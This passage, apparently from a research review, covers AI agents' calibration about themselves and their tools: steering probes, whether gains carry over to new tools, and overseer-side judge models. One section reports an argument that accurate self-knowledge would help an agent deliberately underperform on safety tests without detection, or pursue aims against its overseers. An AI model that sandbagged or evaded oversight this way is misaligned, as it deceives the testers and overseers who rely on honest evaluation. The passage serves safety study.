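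The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it writes without changing its weights. They first fitted probes to the hidden states just after the code executor returned its first result. The probes separated correct outputs from altered ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all three models, even when the model went on to accept both. The researchers then computed the average difference between the states for correct and altered outputs, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states as the model wrote its answer.

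At a low strength, this made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer errors and answer more problems correctly, with no loss when the executor worked. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer errors, but without a similar gain in accuracy. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right. The models' internal states seem to register something odd about a wrong output, as they often register that a tool isn't needed, but this seems to have too little influence on the answer. The probes may partly detect superficial signs, such as extra decimal places in a number the researchers rescaled.

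### Whether the gains carry over to new tools

This training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools, which agents constantly meet. Zeng and colleagues tested only maths with a Python interpreter, and they caution that their findings may not apply to search engines or other services. The ALFWorld and TextWorld agents were each tested in the environment they had trained on. *SMART* used new test sets but the same kinds of tool as in training.

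The objection is stronger for some beliefs than for others. A model's ability to translate German doesn't depend on which translation tool is available, so a better estimate of p_self should be useful with any of them. The confidence reward's results on unfamiliar questions suggest that some of this self-knowledge carries over. But p_tool is specific to one tool, and it can change overnight if the provider swaps the model behind it. Earlier training can't supply that number, so an agent will still need a record of the tool's results. Habits such as retrying after a lost connection fall in between, since they are useful with many tools but harmful with one that is broken.

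A more accurate p_self can also make choices worse if p_tool stays wrong, because the two errors may have been cancelling each other out, as they did in the lease example.

### When self-knowledge is dangerous

Barkan and colleagues raise a different objection, that an agent with accurate self-knowledge may be more dangerous in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals. A failed action may expose an agent that someone is using to do harm, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to that person. The same applies to an agent pursuing its own aims against its overseers' wishes. A model that deliberately underperformed on a safety test would also need to know which questions it could answer. If it overrated itself, it would score well below its target, and testers would probably notice.

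On this argument, overconfidence currently limits some of the risks from AI agents, though Barkan and colleagues do not recommend preserving it. They conclude that calibration could improve quickly in future models and that researchers should keep measuring it.

The concern applies mainly to confidence before acting. Training an agent to prefer narrow tools reduces the damage it can do and doesn't require it to know its own abilities. Where developers do want estimates of success, they could keep them outside the agent. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge whether another model's answers were right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the 0.03 of the model that judged its own answers, but it ranked answers less well on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68. An overseer could use such a model to decide when to stop an agent without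 making the agent better at choosing when to act, but would have to run a second large model.

Overconfidence would be a poor safeguard. It also leads agents to take on ordinary work and fail at it, and it was already shrinking in the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested.
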